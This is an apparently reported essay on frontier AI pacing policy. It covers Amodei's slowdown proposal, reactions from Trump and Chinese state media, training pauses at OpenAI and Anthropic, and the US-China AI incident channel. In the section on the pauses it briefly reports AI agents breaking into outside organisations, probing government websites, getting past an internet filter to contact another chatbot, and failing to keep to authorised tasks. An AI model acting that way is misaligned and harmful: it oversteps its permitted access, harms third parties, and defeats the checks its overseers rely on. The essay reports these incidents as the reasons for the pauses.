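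Trump's refusal matters more than any of these objections, because two of Amodei's three steps need the government. Within days Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. That explains why executives might ask for rules, but gives little reason to adopt them. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump also said that "whoever wins AI wins". A president who believes this will think any slowdown helps China.

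Chinese commentators saw the proposal as an attack on China. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, which accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI with technological barriers, preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of global rule-making. The charge about technological barriers is accurate for chips, which Amodei openly wants to deny China. The charge about rule-making is unfair, because the plan's third step is coordination with governments such as China's. But Chinese officials have little reason to trust an offer to slow down together from someone who also wants to widen America's lead over China.

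### The pauses

OpenAI paused first, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In August it announced that it had suspended, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. After finding that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

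A second round followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

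Rivals do not seem to have waited for OpenAI. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon. Yet OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and was again close to the front. A developer evidently does not need a large lead to stop for some weeks, at least when it fears what its own agents might do. These pauses were too short to test whether it would need one to stop for six months.

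Anthropic's next delay was more deliberate. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a law that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

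The 14-day wait slows Anthropic only a little, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one triples it. After two weeks Anthropic has lost the progress it would make in 14 days without either model, which it can make up in less than five days with the new one. A wait of 60 to 90 days would take 20 to 30 days to make up. Anthropic gives up more with the six-week delay, but that is also much shorter than the four-month lead it briefly held in early November. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% on the news, so investors do not seem to have expected much harm. By early December it was too soon to tell whether competitors would match the delay.

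Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He also wants Anthropic to stay in front because he thinks other companies copy its safety practices when recruits and customers reward those practices, and that this works best if Anthropic leads. He admits that leading also accelerates the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic could set the same example from second place. If so, Anthropic could give up more of its lead than it has so far.

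### Washington and Beijing

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in late September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called the China-US AI dialogue. The next exchange was due by November. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei welcomed the reporting channel and asked the United States to seek to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

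Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, had suggested when he signed the July letter that an agreement between these two countries would be enough to begin with. The hotline is a modest start that one government could use to warn the other about runaway agents, and over time such warnings might change how each judges the danger. But the hotline does not limit how fast either country builds AI, and days after the summit Trump was still promising never to "stifle" the industry.
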